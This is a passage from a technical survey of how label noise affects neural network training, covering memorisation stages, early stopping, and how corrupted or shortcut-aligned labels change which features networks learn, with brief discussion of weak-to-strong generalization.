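Liu and colleagues proved that this sequence doesn't require a deep network. In their model, the two classes form clouds of points centred on +v and −v, where v is a direction in a space with many dimensions. The number of inputs lies between (1 − η)n and n, so it is nearly as large as the number of examples. If the clouds are narrow enough in each single direction, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent goes through the following changes:

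- At first, the gradient points largely along v, because most labels are correct. The classifier becomes more accurate on the mislabelled examples than it was at the start.
- During this period, the pushes from clean examples shrink and those from mislabelled ones grow.
- With unlimited training, the classifier memorises every wrong label. It uses the directions at right angles to v, of which there are enough to tell the examples apart.

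A linear classifier has no hidden features to learn, however. In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved a result about two stages of training in a convolutional network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each input in their model has two patches. One contains the signal yμ, where y is the true class and μ is a fixed pattern of d numbers. The other contains random noise ξ with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each example and unrelated to its class. Each label is then flipped with a probability below one half that may differ between the classes.

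The researchers split the weights of each hidden unit into a part along the signal and a part along each example's noise patch. In each step of full-batch gradient descent, the signal part grows in proportion to ‖μ‖² times the number of clean examples minus the number of mislabelled ones. The part along a single noise patch grows in proportion to that patch's squared length, about σ²d. If every unit responded to every example, the ratio of these early growth rates would be

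(1 − 2η) · n‖μ‖² / (σ²d)

This ratio is the n(1 − 2η) from the small calculation, adjusted for the relative size of the signal and the noise. In the researchers' simulation, n = 100, ‖μ‖ = 20, d = 2,000, σ = 1 and η = 0.1, so the ratio is 16. In a ReLU network it is closer to 8, because each unit responds to the signal from only one of the two classes.

The theorem assumes that n‖μ‖²/(σ²d) stays within constant bounds as the problem grows, so the network learns the signal and memorises the noise at about the same speed. It also assumes small initial weights, a small step size, and d at least of order n², which makes the noise patches nearly orthogonal.

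Under these assumptions, the first stage ends with the signal part larger than every noise part, and the network assigns every training example, including the mislabelled ones, to its true class. In the second stage, the training loss approaches zero. The network still classifies the clean examples correctly but now reproduces the wrong labels of a fixed share of the training set. Its test error is then at least half the smaller of the two flip rates. If training stops at the end of the first stage, the test error is at most e^(−d/(Cn)) for some constant C, which is tiny when d is much larger than n. Without flipped labels, the test error stays small to the end of training.

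The lower bound on the final error depends on an unusual choice of test data. Each test input contains the noise patch of some training example, with fresh noise added. Han and colleagues use this design to imitate incidental features that recur in real data. If the training example was mislabelled, the network can give the test input the same wrong label. In the calculation with 100 examples, private inputs never recur, so memorising them does no damage. In practice, the damage depends on how closely new data resemble the memorised details.

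An experiment on photographs of airplanes and automobiles suggests that training in practice can look much like what the proof describes. With 20% of the training labels flipped, a standard convolutional network's accuracy at predicting the wrong labels on the mislabelled images first fell and later rose to 100%. Maps of the pixels that influenced its predictions showed wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41, but scattered background detail at epochs 81 and 121. The network remained less accurate on new images than one trained without flips. The proof covers only random flips and a shallow network.

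### How memorisation proceeds

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) give the most detailed measurements of the two stages. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units on the 60,000 MNIST training images. They spread the wrong labels evenly across the nine incorrect digits. They trained for 200 epochs with the Adam optimiser and a batch size of 256, and repeated the training ten times at each noise rate.

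| Wrong labels η | Mislabelled examples given their true label at epoch 5 | Mislabelled examples memorised by epoch 200 | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.963 | 0.979 | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.957 | 0.980 | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.938 | 0.974 | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.828 | 0.962 | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, the networks had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. They passed 10% around epochs 10 to 12 and half around epochs 18 to 23. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before memorisation was measurable, so a stopping rule that waits for clear signs of memorisation stops training slightly late.

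The final test accuracies are close to 1 − η. A classifier that gave each new digit the label of a very similar training image, right or wrong, would score about the same. The networks may have ended up doing something like this, though we can't tell from the accuracies alone. With no wrong labels, test accuracy under the same training peaked at 98.6% and ended at 98.5%, so memorising the wrong labels caused the damage, not long training itself.

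The noise rate η affects the early stage much as the small calculation predicts. The share of correct labels exceeds the share for any particular wrong digit by (1 − η) − η/9, which is 0.78 at η = 0.2 but only 0.11 at η = 0.8. Early predictions for mislabelled examples are noticeably worse at the higher noise rate.

When every label is wrong, the surplus is negative. In Baygorrea and Gomes's test of this case, the networks' accuracy on new digits fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Labels that are never correct still carry information about the true class, and the networks learned to avoid that class. When the researchers instead drew each label from all ten digits, so that some were right by chance, accuracy was 10.1%.

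Errors can also share a pattern in less extreme cases. In one variation, each mislabelled digit received the label of the next digit, so a mislabelled 3 always became a 4. At η = 0.4, the networks predicted the next digit for 21% of the mislabelled examples after one epoch. That figure would have been 19% if they had made this mistake only as often as they did on clean examples. Most of the apparent memorisation was therefore a general tendency to confuse each digit with the next, which the networks had learned from the pattern in the errors.

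The main sequence also appeared when the researchers replaced Adam with momentum SGD (which carries part of each step into the next), when they penalised large weights, and when they used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. All the runs used the same small architecture, so these figures describe the sequence well but don't show how the timing would change in a large modern network.

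### A task in which wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, report the opposite order. They trained networks with one hidden layer on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network receives the two numbers as separate symbols and chooses among 113 answers. They trained on half of the 12,769 possible pairs and replaced a share of the answers with random wrong ones.

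The experiments used full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole training set. At the start of training, accuracy on the wrong labels rose slightly earlier than accuracy on the clean ones. This happened with several optimisers and in both small and large networks. The gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

To explain the effect, Liu and Lu split the total loss into a clean part L_c and a noisy part L_n. A small step down the combined gradient lowers the loss of an average clean example and an average mislabelled one in proportion to

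s_c = ∇L_c · (∇L_c + ∇L_n) / N_c

s_n = ∇L_n · (∇L_c + ∇L_n) / N_n

where N_c and N_n are the numbers of clean and mislabelled examples. At the beginning of training, the researchers found that the two gradients partly opposed each other, yet both s_c and s_n were positive. They argue that because the noisy group is smaller, each of its members can receive a larger share of the progress. In small-batch training, by contrast, each step contains different wrong labels, so the push towards any particular one is less consistent.

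Group size alone doesn't explain the result. In the example with 100 labels, s_c is 15.3 and s_n is −14.8, so the first step increases the loss on the mislabelled examples, even though they are the smaller group. Without the shared feature, s_c and s_n are both 0.25, whatever the sizes of the two groups. A conflict between the gradients doesn't favour the smaller group either, because the harm it does is divided among fewer examples. Liu and Lu give the signs of these quantities but no measured values, so their account is incomplete.

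The comparison suggests why clean labels lose their usual advantage in modular addition. Knowing one of the two numbers reveals nothing about the answer, so at first the clean examples have no simple shared feature to reinforce, and the network has to memorise correct and wrong answers alike.

The task may even put the clean examples at a slight disadvantage. Two correct sums that share their first number always have different answers, and pushing the network towards one answer lowers its output for the others. Training on one clean example therefore tends to work against learning others that share a number with it, while random wrong answers don't conflict systematically in this way. This would also explain why the gap is larger when more of the labels are clean, but the conjecture would need its own experiment.

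Liu and Lu also present an MNIST experiment as evidence that the reversal is more general. They trained a network with two hidden layers on the full batch, so each epoch was a single step. "Accuracy" on the mislabelled images means agreement with their wrong labels. The last column of the table gives the agreement expected if the network treated mislabelled images like clean ones and spread its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong digits.

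| Wrong labels η | Epoch | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on mislabelled images | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 6.0% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.8% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.8% |

The measurements are close to the figures expected by chance. After one step the network misclassified almost every clean image, and a network that is usually wrong will match some wrong labels by accident. The MNIST result is therefore poor evidence that the network fitted the wrong labels first. Chance cannot explain the modular addition result in the same way, because accuracy on the wrong labels rose to high levels, while a random guess is right less than 1% of the time.

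Full-batch training alone probably does not cause the reversal, because both proofs of the usual order, for the linear classifier and for the convolutional network, assume full-batch gradient descent. Modular addition, however, lacks a shared feature that the network can use from the start. The general claim should therefore be that networks fit clean labels first when the clean examples share such a feature and the errors do not.

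### When early stopping helps

If networks learn the correct pattern first and the errors later, stopping training between the two stages should preserve the accuracy reached in the first stage. The right moment is hard to find without clean labels. Baygorrea and Gomes compared several stopping rules on MNIST. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy each rule lost relative to the best epoch.

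| Stopping rule | η = 0 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.4 | η = 0.6 | η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train for all 200 epochs | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 0.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Best accuracy on 1,000 held-out noisy labels | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Label Wave | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Watching the training loss hardly helps, because the loss keeps falling while the network memorises errors. Held-out labels work well even though they contain just as many errors, since the network has never trained on them and cannot have memorised them. If its true accuracy is a, its expected agreement with the held-out labels is

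(1 − η)a + (η/9)(1 − a)

The agreement rises with a as long as η is below 0.9, so both measures should peak at about the same epoch. But at η = 0.8, a gain of ten points in true accuracy raises the agreement by only about one point. A small held-out set is then a less reliable guide, and with 500 labels the loss grew from 2.0 to 3.8 points.

Label Wave, which Yuan and colleagues published in 2024, needs no held-out data. It counts how many training examples change their predicted class from one epoch to the next and stops training when this number first reaches a minimum. Predictions settle as the network learns the shared pattern, then start to change again as it memorises the wrong labels. The results in the table come from the best of several settings, which the researchers chose using clean labels, so results without such labels might be a little worse.

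Stopping also ends any further learning from the clean examples. Liu and colleagues therefore tried to continue training without memorising the errors. For each example they kept a target t, a set of class probabilities computed from the network's own earlier outputs, and added a term to the usual loss:

(λ/n) · Σ ln(1 − p·t)

Here p is the network's current set of probabilities and λ controls the strength of the term. The term is lowest when the current prediction agrees with the earlier ones. For a clean example, the gradient of the ordinary loss shrinks once the network has learned the label, and the new term keeps the total gradient from vanishing. For a mislabelled example, the gradients of the two terms largely cancel. The method performed about as well as the best alternatives of its time on several benchmarks. Like early stopping, it depends on the early predictions being mostly right.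 Other methods use the same early predictions to pick out examples whose labels are probably wrong.

Stopping training early would be a mistake in modular addition. Liu and Lu's networks quickly reached 100% training accuracy, including on the wrong labels, but their test accuracy improved substantially only much later, a delay known as *grokking*. They kept learning the addition rule after memorising the errors, and the rule was often stronger in their weights than in their predictions.

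Liu and Lu showed this using the fact that networks represent modular addition as periodic waves. They kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights. After this filtering, a network trained with 80% wrong labels was almost perfectly accurate on new sums. Filtering worked less completely in a transformer, raising test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and reducing agreement with the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8%. The method requires knowing in advance what form the rule takes. When they instead selected whole hidden units without relying on periodicity, test accuracy improved much less.

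Early stopping can also keep a network from learning useful features on ordinary data, such as the weak mode in Lampinen and Ganguli's theory or, when the network learns a shortcut first, the core feature. In Waterbirds, the minority examples show birds against mismatched backgrounds, but their labels are correct. Stopping before the network fits these examples also stops it before it learns to classify by the bird instead of the background.

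## How corrupted labels change which feature wins

When a core feature and a shortcut compete, the effect of wrong labels depends on where the errors fall. Errors spread evenly over the training set make both features less reliable without changing which is more reliable, but errors concentrated on the minority examples can make the shortcut more reliable than the core feature.

### Uniform flips

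Suppose every label in a two-class training set flips with probability η, whatever the input. A feature with reliability ρ agrees with the new label if it was right and the label stayed the same, or if it was wrong and the label flipped. Its new reliability is

ρ′ = (1 − η)ρ + η(1 − ρ)

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives

2ρ′ − 1 = (1 − 2η)(2ρ − 1)

Every feature's correlation with the label is therefore multiplied by the same factor, 1 − 2η, and so is the gap between any two features' correlations. At η = 0.2, a gap of 0.10 becomes 0.06. The ranking stays the same as long as η is below 0.5.

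Label flips also slow the learning of all features by the same factor, because the first gradient step is proportional to 2ρ − 1. A two-layer linear network learns its features in the same order, but at η = 0.2 it takes roughly 1.7 times as long to learn each one.

Flipping labels also doesn't change the proportion by which a learned shortcut slows learning of the core feature. In the earlier set of 1,000 examples, the core feature is always right and the shortcut is right on 900. Flipping 20% of the labels reduces the initial push towards the core feature from 500 to 300. Once the network has learned the shortcut, whose reliability is now 0.74, the push falls to 108, which is 36% of its initial value, the same fraction as with clean labels.

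A flipped label on a majority example makes the core feature and the shortcut wrong at once. This violates the assumption behind the formula 4ρ_s(1 − ρ_s) that an imperfect core feature errs independently of the shortcut. The formula's value of 0.77 at a shortcut reliability of 0.74 is therefore not good evidence that a weaker shortcut leaves more gradient.

These results describe averages, and chance can reverse the ranking when there are few minority examples. With five minority examples and η = 0.4, more than half of them end up with labels that support the shortcut 32% of the time. With 100 minority examples, this happens about 2% of the time.

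### Noise as a stronger preference for simple rules

Even when the core feature keeps its lead, a smaller lead may no longer justify a more complicated rule. Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, made this precise for methods that choose a rule f by minimising

L(f) + λR(f)

Here L(f) is the share of training examples that the rule gets wrong, R(f) is its complexity, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree, and λ is the price of complexity. Uniform flips change the expected error from L(f) to (1 − 2η)L(f) + η. The added η is the same for every rule, so it has no influence on the choice. Dividing the rest by 1 − 2η leaves

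L(f) + (λ/(1 − 2η))·R(f)

Training on noisy labels therefore selects the same rule as training on clean labels with a larger complexity penalty. Suppose the core rule is 0.10 more accurate than the shortcut on clean labels, but its complexity penalty is 0.08 higher.

| Flipped labels η | Accuracy of the core rule | Accuracy of the shortcut | Gain from the core rule | Extra cost | Chosen rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
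| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.08 | Core |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.08 | Core |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Tie |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.08 | Shortcut |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.08 | Shortcut |

The shortcut wins at η = 0.2 even though it is still the less reliable feature. Boner and colleagues proved that the best rule for noisy labels is never more complex than the best rule for clean labels, and that whenever it is simpler, it is less accurate on clean data.

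They tested the prediction on decision trees that predict reoffending and loan default, using an algorithm that searches for the best small tree. They combined 250 noisy copies of each dataset to approximate an average over many random draws of the noise. The trees had fewer leaves as the flip rate rose to 0.3, and their sizes matched those of trees grown on the original labels with the higher penalty λ/(1 − 2η). Accuracy on clean test data hardly changed. But the test data came from the same source as the training data, so a tree that had come to rely on a shortcut would have lost little accuracy.

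Label flips also make strong and weak features harder to tell apart. A feature's reliability falls by η(2ρ − 1), so at η = 0.2 a feature with ρ = 0.95 loses 0.18, while one with ρ = 0.6 loses only 0.04. If an analyst accepts every feature whose reliability is within a fixed distance of the best one's, more features qualify as the noise increases.

The theorem describes the rule that minimises a penalised count of errors, not gradient descent, which usually minimises a smooth loss and may have no explicit penalty. Boner and colleagues leave even the extension to logistic loss to future work, because that loss depends on how far each example lies from the decision boundary.

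In linear classifiers, the effect of corrupted labels depends on the form of the penalty. If a single-layer linear classifier is trained with squared error and a penalty on squared weights, flipping labels uniformly with probability η < 1/2 multiplies all its best weights by 1 − 2η. This doesn't change the sign of the output, so the same feature wins.

Corrupted labels can change which feature wins in a two-layer linear network with a separate path for each feature. Suppose each path has weights a and b, and training minimizes the loss ½(y − f)² plus a penalty of (λ/2)(a² + b²) for each path. The smallest penalty for a combined weight u = ab is then λ|u|. A feature with smaller values needs a larger combined weight to have the same effect on the output, so it incurs a larger penalty.

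Suppose the core feature has size 1 and reliability 1, the shortcut has size 2 and reliability 0.9, and λ = 0.3. For η below 0.25, the penalised loss is lowest when the core feature contributes 0.5 − 2η to the output and the shortcut contributes 0.25. With clean labels, the core feature therefore contributes more than the shortcut, but the shortcut contributes more once η exceeds 0.125. A similar change is plausible in real networks because penalties on large weights are common, though this calculation covers only a linear network trained to its optimum.

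### Errors that follow the shortcut

Now suppose the errors depend on the background instead of being random. Someone labelling birds in a hurry may glance at the water and write "waterbird". This labeller makes no mistakes on majority examples and many on minority ones, and every wrong label agrees with the shortcut.

If the labeller gets 60 of the 100 minority examples wrong in this way, the core feature agrees with 940 of the 1,000 labels, while the shortcut's agreement rises from 900 to 960. The table compares this with the same number of errors spread at random. Its last column gives the total push towards the core feature once the network has fully learned the shortcut.

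| Labels | Core feature right | Shortcut right | Remaining push towards the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1,000 | 900 | 180 |
| 60 random errors (on average) | 940 | 852 | 158 |
| 60 errors that follow the shortcut | 940 | 960 | 72 |

The two features tie at 50 such errors, or 5% of the labels. Random flips would have to affect 50% of the labels to remove the core feature's lead.

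The shortcut already predicts the labels of these 60 examples, so a network does not need to memorise them. It therefore fits these errors among the first, although networks usually fit random errors last. The 40 minority examples with correct labels are now the exceptions to the shortcut, and a network that follows it can fit them only by memorising them or learning another pattern.

Stopping early therefore offers no protection. Using a held-out set from the same labeller to decide when to stop worked well for random errors on MNIST, but it would not help here. The shortcut scores 96% on such a set and the core feature 94%, so the stopping rule would favour the shortcut. A statistically optimal classifier that saw only these two features would also follow the shortcut, since it matches the label in 60% of the cases where the two disagree. Following it would not count as shortcut bias under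 Hermann and colleagues' definition.

When the minority is small, very few labelling errors can make most of its labels match the spurious feature. If a labeller followed the background on 121 of the 240 minority images in Waterbirds, 2.5% of the training set would be mislabelled, and most of the minority labels would then match the background.

### The intended label or the labellers' mistakes?

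*AGI Ruin* (2022), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, applies this concern to AI systems that learn from human feedback. It argues that human raters make predictable errors, so the most accurate model of their ratings must include those errors.

In an online debate about this argument, one side cited Rolnick and colleagues, whose networks learned to recognize MNIST digits despite many random or biased label errors. If networks tolerate so much noise, biased ratings might reduce performance only modestly.

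The other side replied that the correct label had always been at least as common as any wrong one. When the leading wrong label became equally common, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. On this view, a network learns how often each label occurs and outputs the most frequent one. If people label a fifth of the 1s as 7s, the network gives "7" a probability of about 20% and still outputs "1", but it switches to "7" once most of the 1s carry that label.

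The first side objected that labelling a 1 as a 7 in a fifth of cases is already a regular, predictable error, yet it did little harm. It also pointed out that accuracy fell gradually as the noise increased, whereas a network that always outputs the most frequent label should have stayed accurate until the correct label was no longer the most frequent. Limited data may explain the gradual fall, since noisier labels require more examples.

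Much of this disagreement comes from counting different groups of examples. In the example with 60 targeted errors, 94% of all labels are correct, which looks like mild noise, but 60% of the minority examples are labelled wrongly. A network that can recognise both features can also distinguish this minority group, where the most common label is the wrong one. The correct label has to be the most common one within every group that the network can distinguish, not just overall.

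*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) provides more direct evidence. It trains a strong student model on labels from a weaker supervisor model to test whether the student learns the task or copies the supervisor's mistakes. One synthetic test varied how easily the student could imitate the supervisor. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and then labeled another 13,000.

When imitation was very easy, the students did little better than their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors on test data much more often than the supervisors were right. A student that had learned only the correct answers would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, so the extra agreement came from copied errors. The paper contrasts these errors with completely random ones, which a student should be able to overcome with enough data.

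The main experiments on language tasks are harder to interpret. A participant in the same debate estimated from the published charts that the supervisor was right about 60% of the time. The student agreed with the supervisor on roughly 90% of the examples the supervisor got right and 70% of those it got wrong. The student was therefore wrong on about 34% of all examples, and on about 28% of all examples it gave the same wrong answer as the supervisor.

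The student did not necessarily copy 28 points' worth of mistakes, because some examples are hard for both models, and two models trained on correct labels would also share errors. Separating copied errors from shared difficulty requires comparing the student with the same model trained on correct labels. Agreement on the supervisor's errors fell as the student's computing power grew relative to the supervisor's.

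In the theory of *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), the teacher's and student's errors each contain one term from label noise and another from spurious correlations. The student picks up less of the teacher's shortcut information when the two models encode that information less similarly.

### When the core feature is the noisier one

A shortcut can also gain an advantage if label errors affect the core feature but not the shortcut. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022) analyses this case with a numerical label y. The core inputs determine y up to random noise with variance σ_c². In training, the shortcut inputs carry a copy of y with noise of variance σ_s². Because the shortcut copies y after the first noise is added, it reproduces the label's errors.

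If a linear predictor gives a share w of its weight to the core feature and 1 − w to the shortcut, its average squared error is w²σ_c² + (1 − w)²σ_s². This is lowest at

w = σ_s²/(σ_c² + σ_s²)

The core feature gets 80% of the weight when its noise has half the standard deviation of the shortcut's noise, and 20% when its noise has twice the standard deviation.

Retraining the last layer cannot always undo this. The hidden units in Ye and colleagues' two-layer linear network mix both features. If the core signal is weak in that mixture, the new last layer has to amplify it, which also amplifies the shortcut inputs that are now pure noise. When σ_c is below σ_s and training is long, the error after retraining is at most 1 + σ_c²/σ_s² times the best possible. When σ_c is above σ_s, Ye and colleagues proved a lower bound that can grow in proportion to σ_c²/σ_s².

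A test of the theory used Dominoes images and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The core feature was the object in the photograph, and the shortcut was the digit. Each feature had an error rate of 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20%, giving 25 combinations. For each combination, a new last layer was fitted on images whose digits carried no information, once before and once after the network trained on the Dominoes images.

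Training improved accuracy by 6.7 percentage points when the digit was the noisier feature. The benefit shrank as the object's error rate rose relative to the digit's. In the worst case, training on the misleading labels lowered accuracy by 12 points, leaving the network with a poorer encoding of the objects than it had after pretraining.

The Waterbirds experiment comes close to a test of targeted errors. Ye and colleagues wanted to make the bird a less reliable predictor of the label while keeping the background's reliability at 0.95. They flipped equal numbers of majority and minority labels, because flipping a majority label makes it disagree with the background and flipping a minority label makes it agree. But minority images make up only 5% of the training set, so at an overall error rate of 6%, three fifths of them have labels that match their background, and at 10% all of them do.

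The table shows accuracy after last-layer retraining, measured on correct labels. The researchers report accuracy on the worse of the two backgrounds instead of the worst of the four usual groups, so these figures are higher than the worst-group accuracies in earlier sections.

| Wrong labels | Minority images whose label matches the background | Pretrained features, no further training | Trained on Waterbirds |
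|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| 2% | 20% | 92.9% | 93.6% |
| 4% | 40% | 92.6% | 92.8% |
| 6% | 60% | 93.0% | 90.8% |
| 8% | 80% | 92.7% | 88.5% |
| 10% | 100% | 93.1% | 87.6% |

Training starts to do harm between 4% and 6%, the same range in which the background becomes more reliable than the bird and most minority labels begin to match the background. Errors in the retraining labels cannot explain the decline, because the pretrained features stayed at about 93% despite the same errors. The experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from the minority labels alone, because the researchers flipped just as many majority labels.

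CelebA fits the theory less well. With hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut, the benefit of training fell from 2.5 points without errors to 0.5 points at a 10% error rate. It never became negative, although the core feature was by then noisier than the shortcut.

Wrong labels did even more damage to two training methods that emphasise difficult examples. These methods give mislabelled images extra weight, as if they were informative exceptions. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels wrong, their accuracy was 78.6% and 77.8%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training. The second method scored exactly 77.8% with 6%, 8% and 10% of labels wrong. Landbirds make up 77.8% of the test set, so its network probably labelled every bird a landbird.

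Ye and colleagues avoided most of the drop in accuracy by choosing a quarter of the features without using the labels, freezing them, and training the rest as usual. This kept accuracy at 92.4% when 10% of the labels were wrong.

### Noise in the inputs

Uniform label noise weakens every feature by the same factor, but input noise weakens complicated features more. Suppose the inputs are bits and each bit flips with probability p after the label is set. A one-bit feature keeps a fraction 1 − 2p of its correlation with the label. The parity of k bits changes whenever an odd number of them flip, so it keeps only (1 − 2p)^k.

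Suppose the core feature is the parity of four bits, with a reliability of 1, and the shortcut is a single bit, with a reliability of 0.9. Flipping 10% of the bits lowers the core feature's reliability to 0.70 and the shortcut's to 0.82, so the shortcut becomes the more reliable feature even though every label is correct. The two are equally reliable when just under 4% of the bits are flipped.

Noise can also put small features at a disadvantage. Boner and colleagues studied linear classifiers with the exponential loss e^(−y·f) and added random noise of standard deviation σ to every input. On average, the noise multiplies the loss by e^(σ²‖w‖²/2), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The noise therefore penalizes large weights. A feature a quarter the size of another needs four times the weight to have the same effect, which adds 16 times as much to ‖w‖².

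In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied transformers trained on noisy inputs. They generated random strings of bits, used a rule to label each string, and then flipped some of the bits. They trained the transformers on the noisy strings and tested them on clean ones to see whether the models had learned the rule.

The transformers succeeded on some rules. On the majority vote of three or five bits hidden among 20 to 50, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs, an older type of sequence network. Transformers also learned a four-bit parity from noisy inputs more often than LSTMs did. But majorities of an odd number of bits and parities are unusual, because the rule that generated the labels is also the best rule for predicting those labels from noisy inputs.

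For most rules, the best predictor from noisy inputs is a smoother rule than the original. The researchers measured a rule's *sensitivity* by adding up, over all the bits, the probability that flipping that bit alone changes the answer. A random rule on n bits has an average sensitivity of n/2. When n is large, their formula for the best predictor's average sensitivity gives about 0.43n if 10% of the bits flip and 0.34n if 20% do.

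Peters and colleagues trained transformers on 3,200 random rules that each depended on five to eight bits. The networks came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs but usually failed on clean ones. They did worse where the best predictor was much less sensitive than the original rule. Any method that minimises errors on noisy data should move away from the original rule, so these results alone do not demonstrate a simplicity bias.

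To isolate the bias, they constructed a rule that was almost as accurate on noisy inputs as the best predictor but much more sensitive. A learner with no preference for simple rules could have learned either. The transformers learned the simpler rule, while the LSTMs memorised their training data and learned neither. Adding a loss term that rewarded sensitivity let transformers learn the original rule, but only when the term's strength was within a narrow range. The added term did not help in another case, where the simpler rule was much more accurate on noisy data.

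The experiments used uniformly random bits that flipped independently. Peters and colleagues note that the effect requires fairly high noise rates, which natural datasets may not have.

### Pretraining on wrong labels

Vashisht, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features*, report what looks like the opposite effect. They first trained networks on data with 10% of the labels flipped, until the networks had fitted most of the wrong labels too, and then continued training on the correct labels. They conclude that the first stage encourages networks to learn more complex and varied features.

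The table shows accuracy after shuffling a feature across the test examples, the usual way to test reliance on it. The number before each arrow is for ordinary training, and the number after it is for noisy pretraining. For the slab data, the harder feature is the first of three slabs.

| Data | Reliability of the easy feature | Easy feature shuffled | Harder feature shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear feature and slabs | 1 | 50.3% → 64.2% | 100% → 91.6% |
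| Digits and clothing | 1 | 52.5% → 53.6% | 98.3% → 88.6% |
| Digits and clothing | 0.95 | 93.1% → 81.2% | 56.5% → 57.2% |
| Digits and photographs | 1 | 50.9% → 51.4% | 99.8% → 99.6% |
| Digits and photographs | 0.95 | 54.6% → 53.5% | 87.1% → 92.3% |

The slab result supports the claim. After noisy pretraining, the networks could classify some examples without the linear feature, and they lost accuracy when the first slab was shuffled.

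The first result on digits and clothing is weaker evidence. Shuffling the clothing now hurt performance somewhat, but shuffling the digits hurt it almost as much as before, so the networks had not learned to classify by clothing alone. They may have combined the two features, or they may have memorised individual examples partly by their clothing.

When the digits had a reliability of 0.95, noisy pretraining made the networks rely on them more. After ordinary training, the networks classified mostly by clothing, the more reliable feature, and they lost much less accuracy when the digits were random than they did after noisy pretraining. The change was in the same direction with the photographs, but smaller.

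One possible reason is that most labels that contradict the digit also contradict the clothing. With 10% flips, about 14% of the labels contradict the digit, but only about a third of these belong to correctly labelled exceptions that the clothing would explain. A network that memorises the whole 14% can fit the exceptions without learning the clothing, and little gradient then remains in the second stage to change what it has learned. This is a conjecture, because Vashisht and colleagues did not test how the networks fitted the exceptions.

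On Waterbirds, accuracy on images with mismatched backgrounds rose from 38.5% to 44.1% when the background was perfectly reliable in training, and from 44.4% to 46.9% when its reliability was 0.95. Accuracy on matching images fell by 7.1 and 6.3 points. The test set contains equal numbers of each kind, so overall accuracy fell in both cases. Accuracy on both kinds also moved towards 50%, as it would if the networks had simply become less consistent.

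Results with label smoothing also cast doubt on whether memorising wrong labels is what helps. Label smoothing replaces each label with a mixture of the correct class and an even spread over all classes, so there are no wrong labels to memorise. Used alone with the perfectly reliable background, it raised accuracy on mismatched images to 43.5%, nearly as much as noisy pretraining did, and lowered accuracy on matching images by less than one point. However, results varied considerably between runs.

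Vashisht and colleagues suggest that a network fits the wrong labels with a complicated decision boundary and then cannot return to a simple one. This would be compatible with the result that noise favours simple rules, because Boner and colleagues consider rules that are penalised for complexity and therefore leave random errors unfitted, whereas the networks in Vashisht and colleagues' work trained until they had fitted most of the errors. The image experiments used fully connected networks with mostly 10 or 20 units per layer, so they are weak evidence of what noisy pretraining would do in a large convolutional network or transformer.

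## When exceptions to a shortcut are memorised instead of explained

A network that follows a shortcut with a reliability of 0.95 misclassifies one training example in 20. To reduce the remaining loss, it can learn the core feature, which predicts the labels of these exceptions, or it can memorise the exceptions one by one. Either way its training accuracy can reach 100%, but only a network that has learned the core feature will correctly classify new examples where the shortcut fails.

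Qiu and colleagues trained their networks on new examples at every step, so the networks could not memorise them. Most training runs repeat the same examples many times, which makes memorising possible.

### The price of an exception

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a model on inputs containing a small core feature, which always matched the label, and a shortcut scaled up by a factor of five, with ρ_s = 0.9. In one version, each input also contained many random values, unrelated to the label, that the model could use to memorise examples. Without these values, the model learned the shortcut first, then shifted towards the core feature and eventually classified new minority examples correctly. With them, it used the random values to fit the minority examples in the training set. The training loss fell to zero, which left no gradient to move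 the model towards the core feature, so it failed on new minority examples.

The earlier set of 1,000 examples has a core feature of size 1 that is always right and a shortcut of size 5 that is right on 900. Each example now also has a private input of size κ. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero weights, ends at the linear classifier that fits every label exactly with the smallest sum of squared weights. The last column of the table shows that classifier's output on a new minority example, where a positive value is correct.

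| Size of private inputs κ | Core feature's contribution | Shortcut's contribution | Output on a new minority example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.54 | −0.24 |

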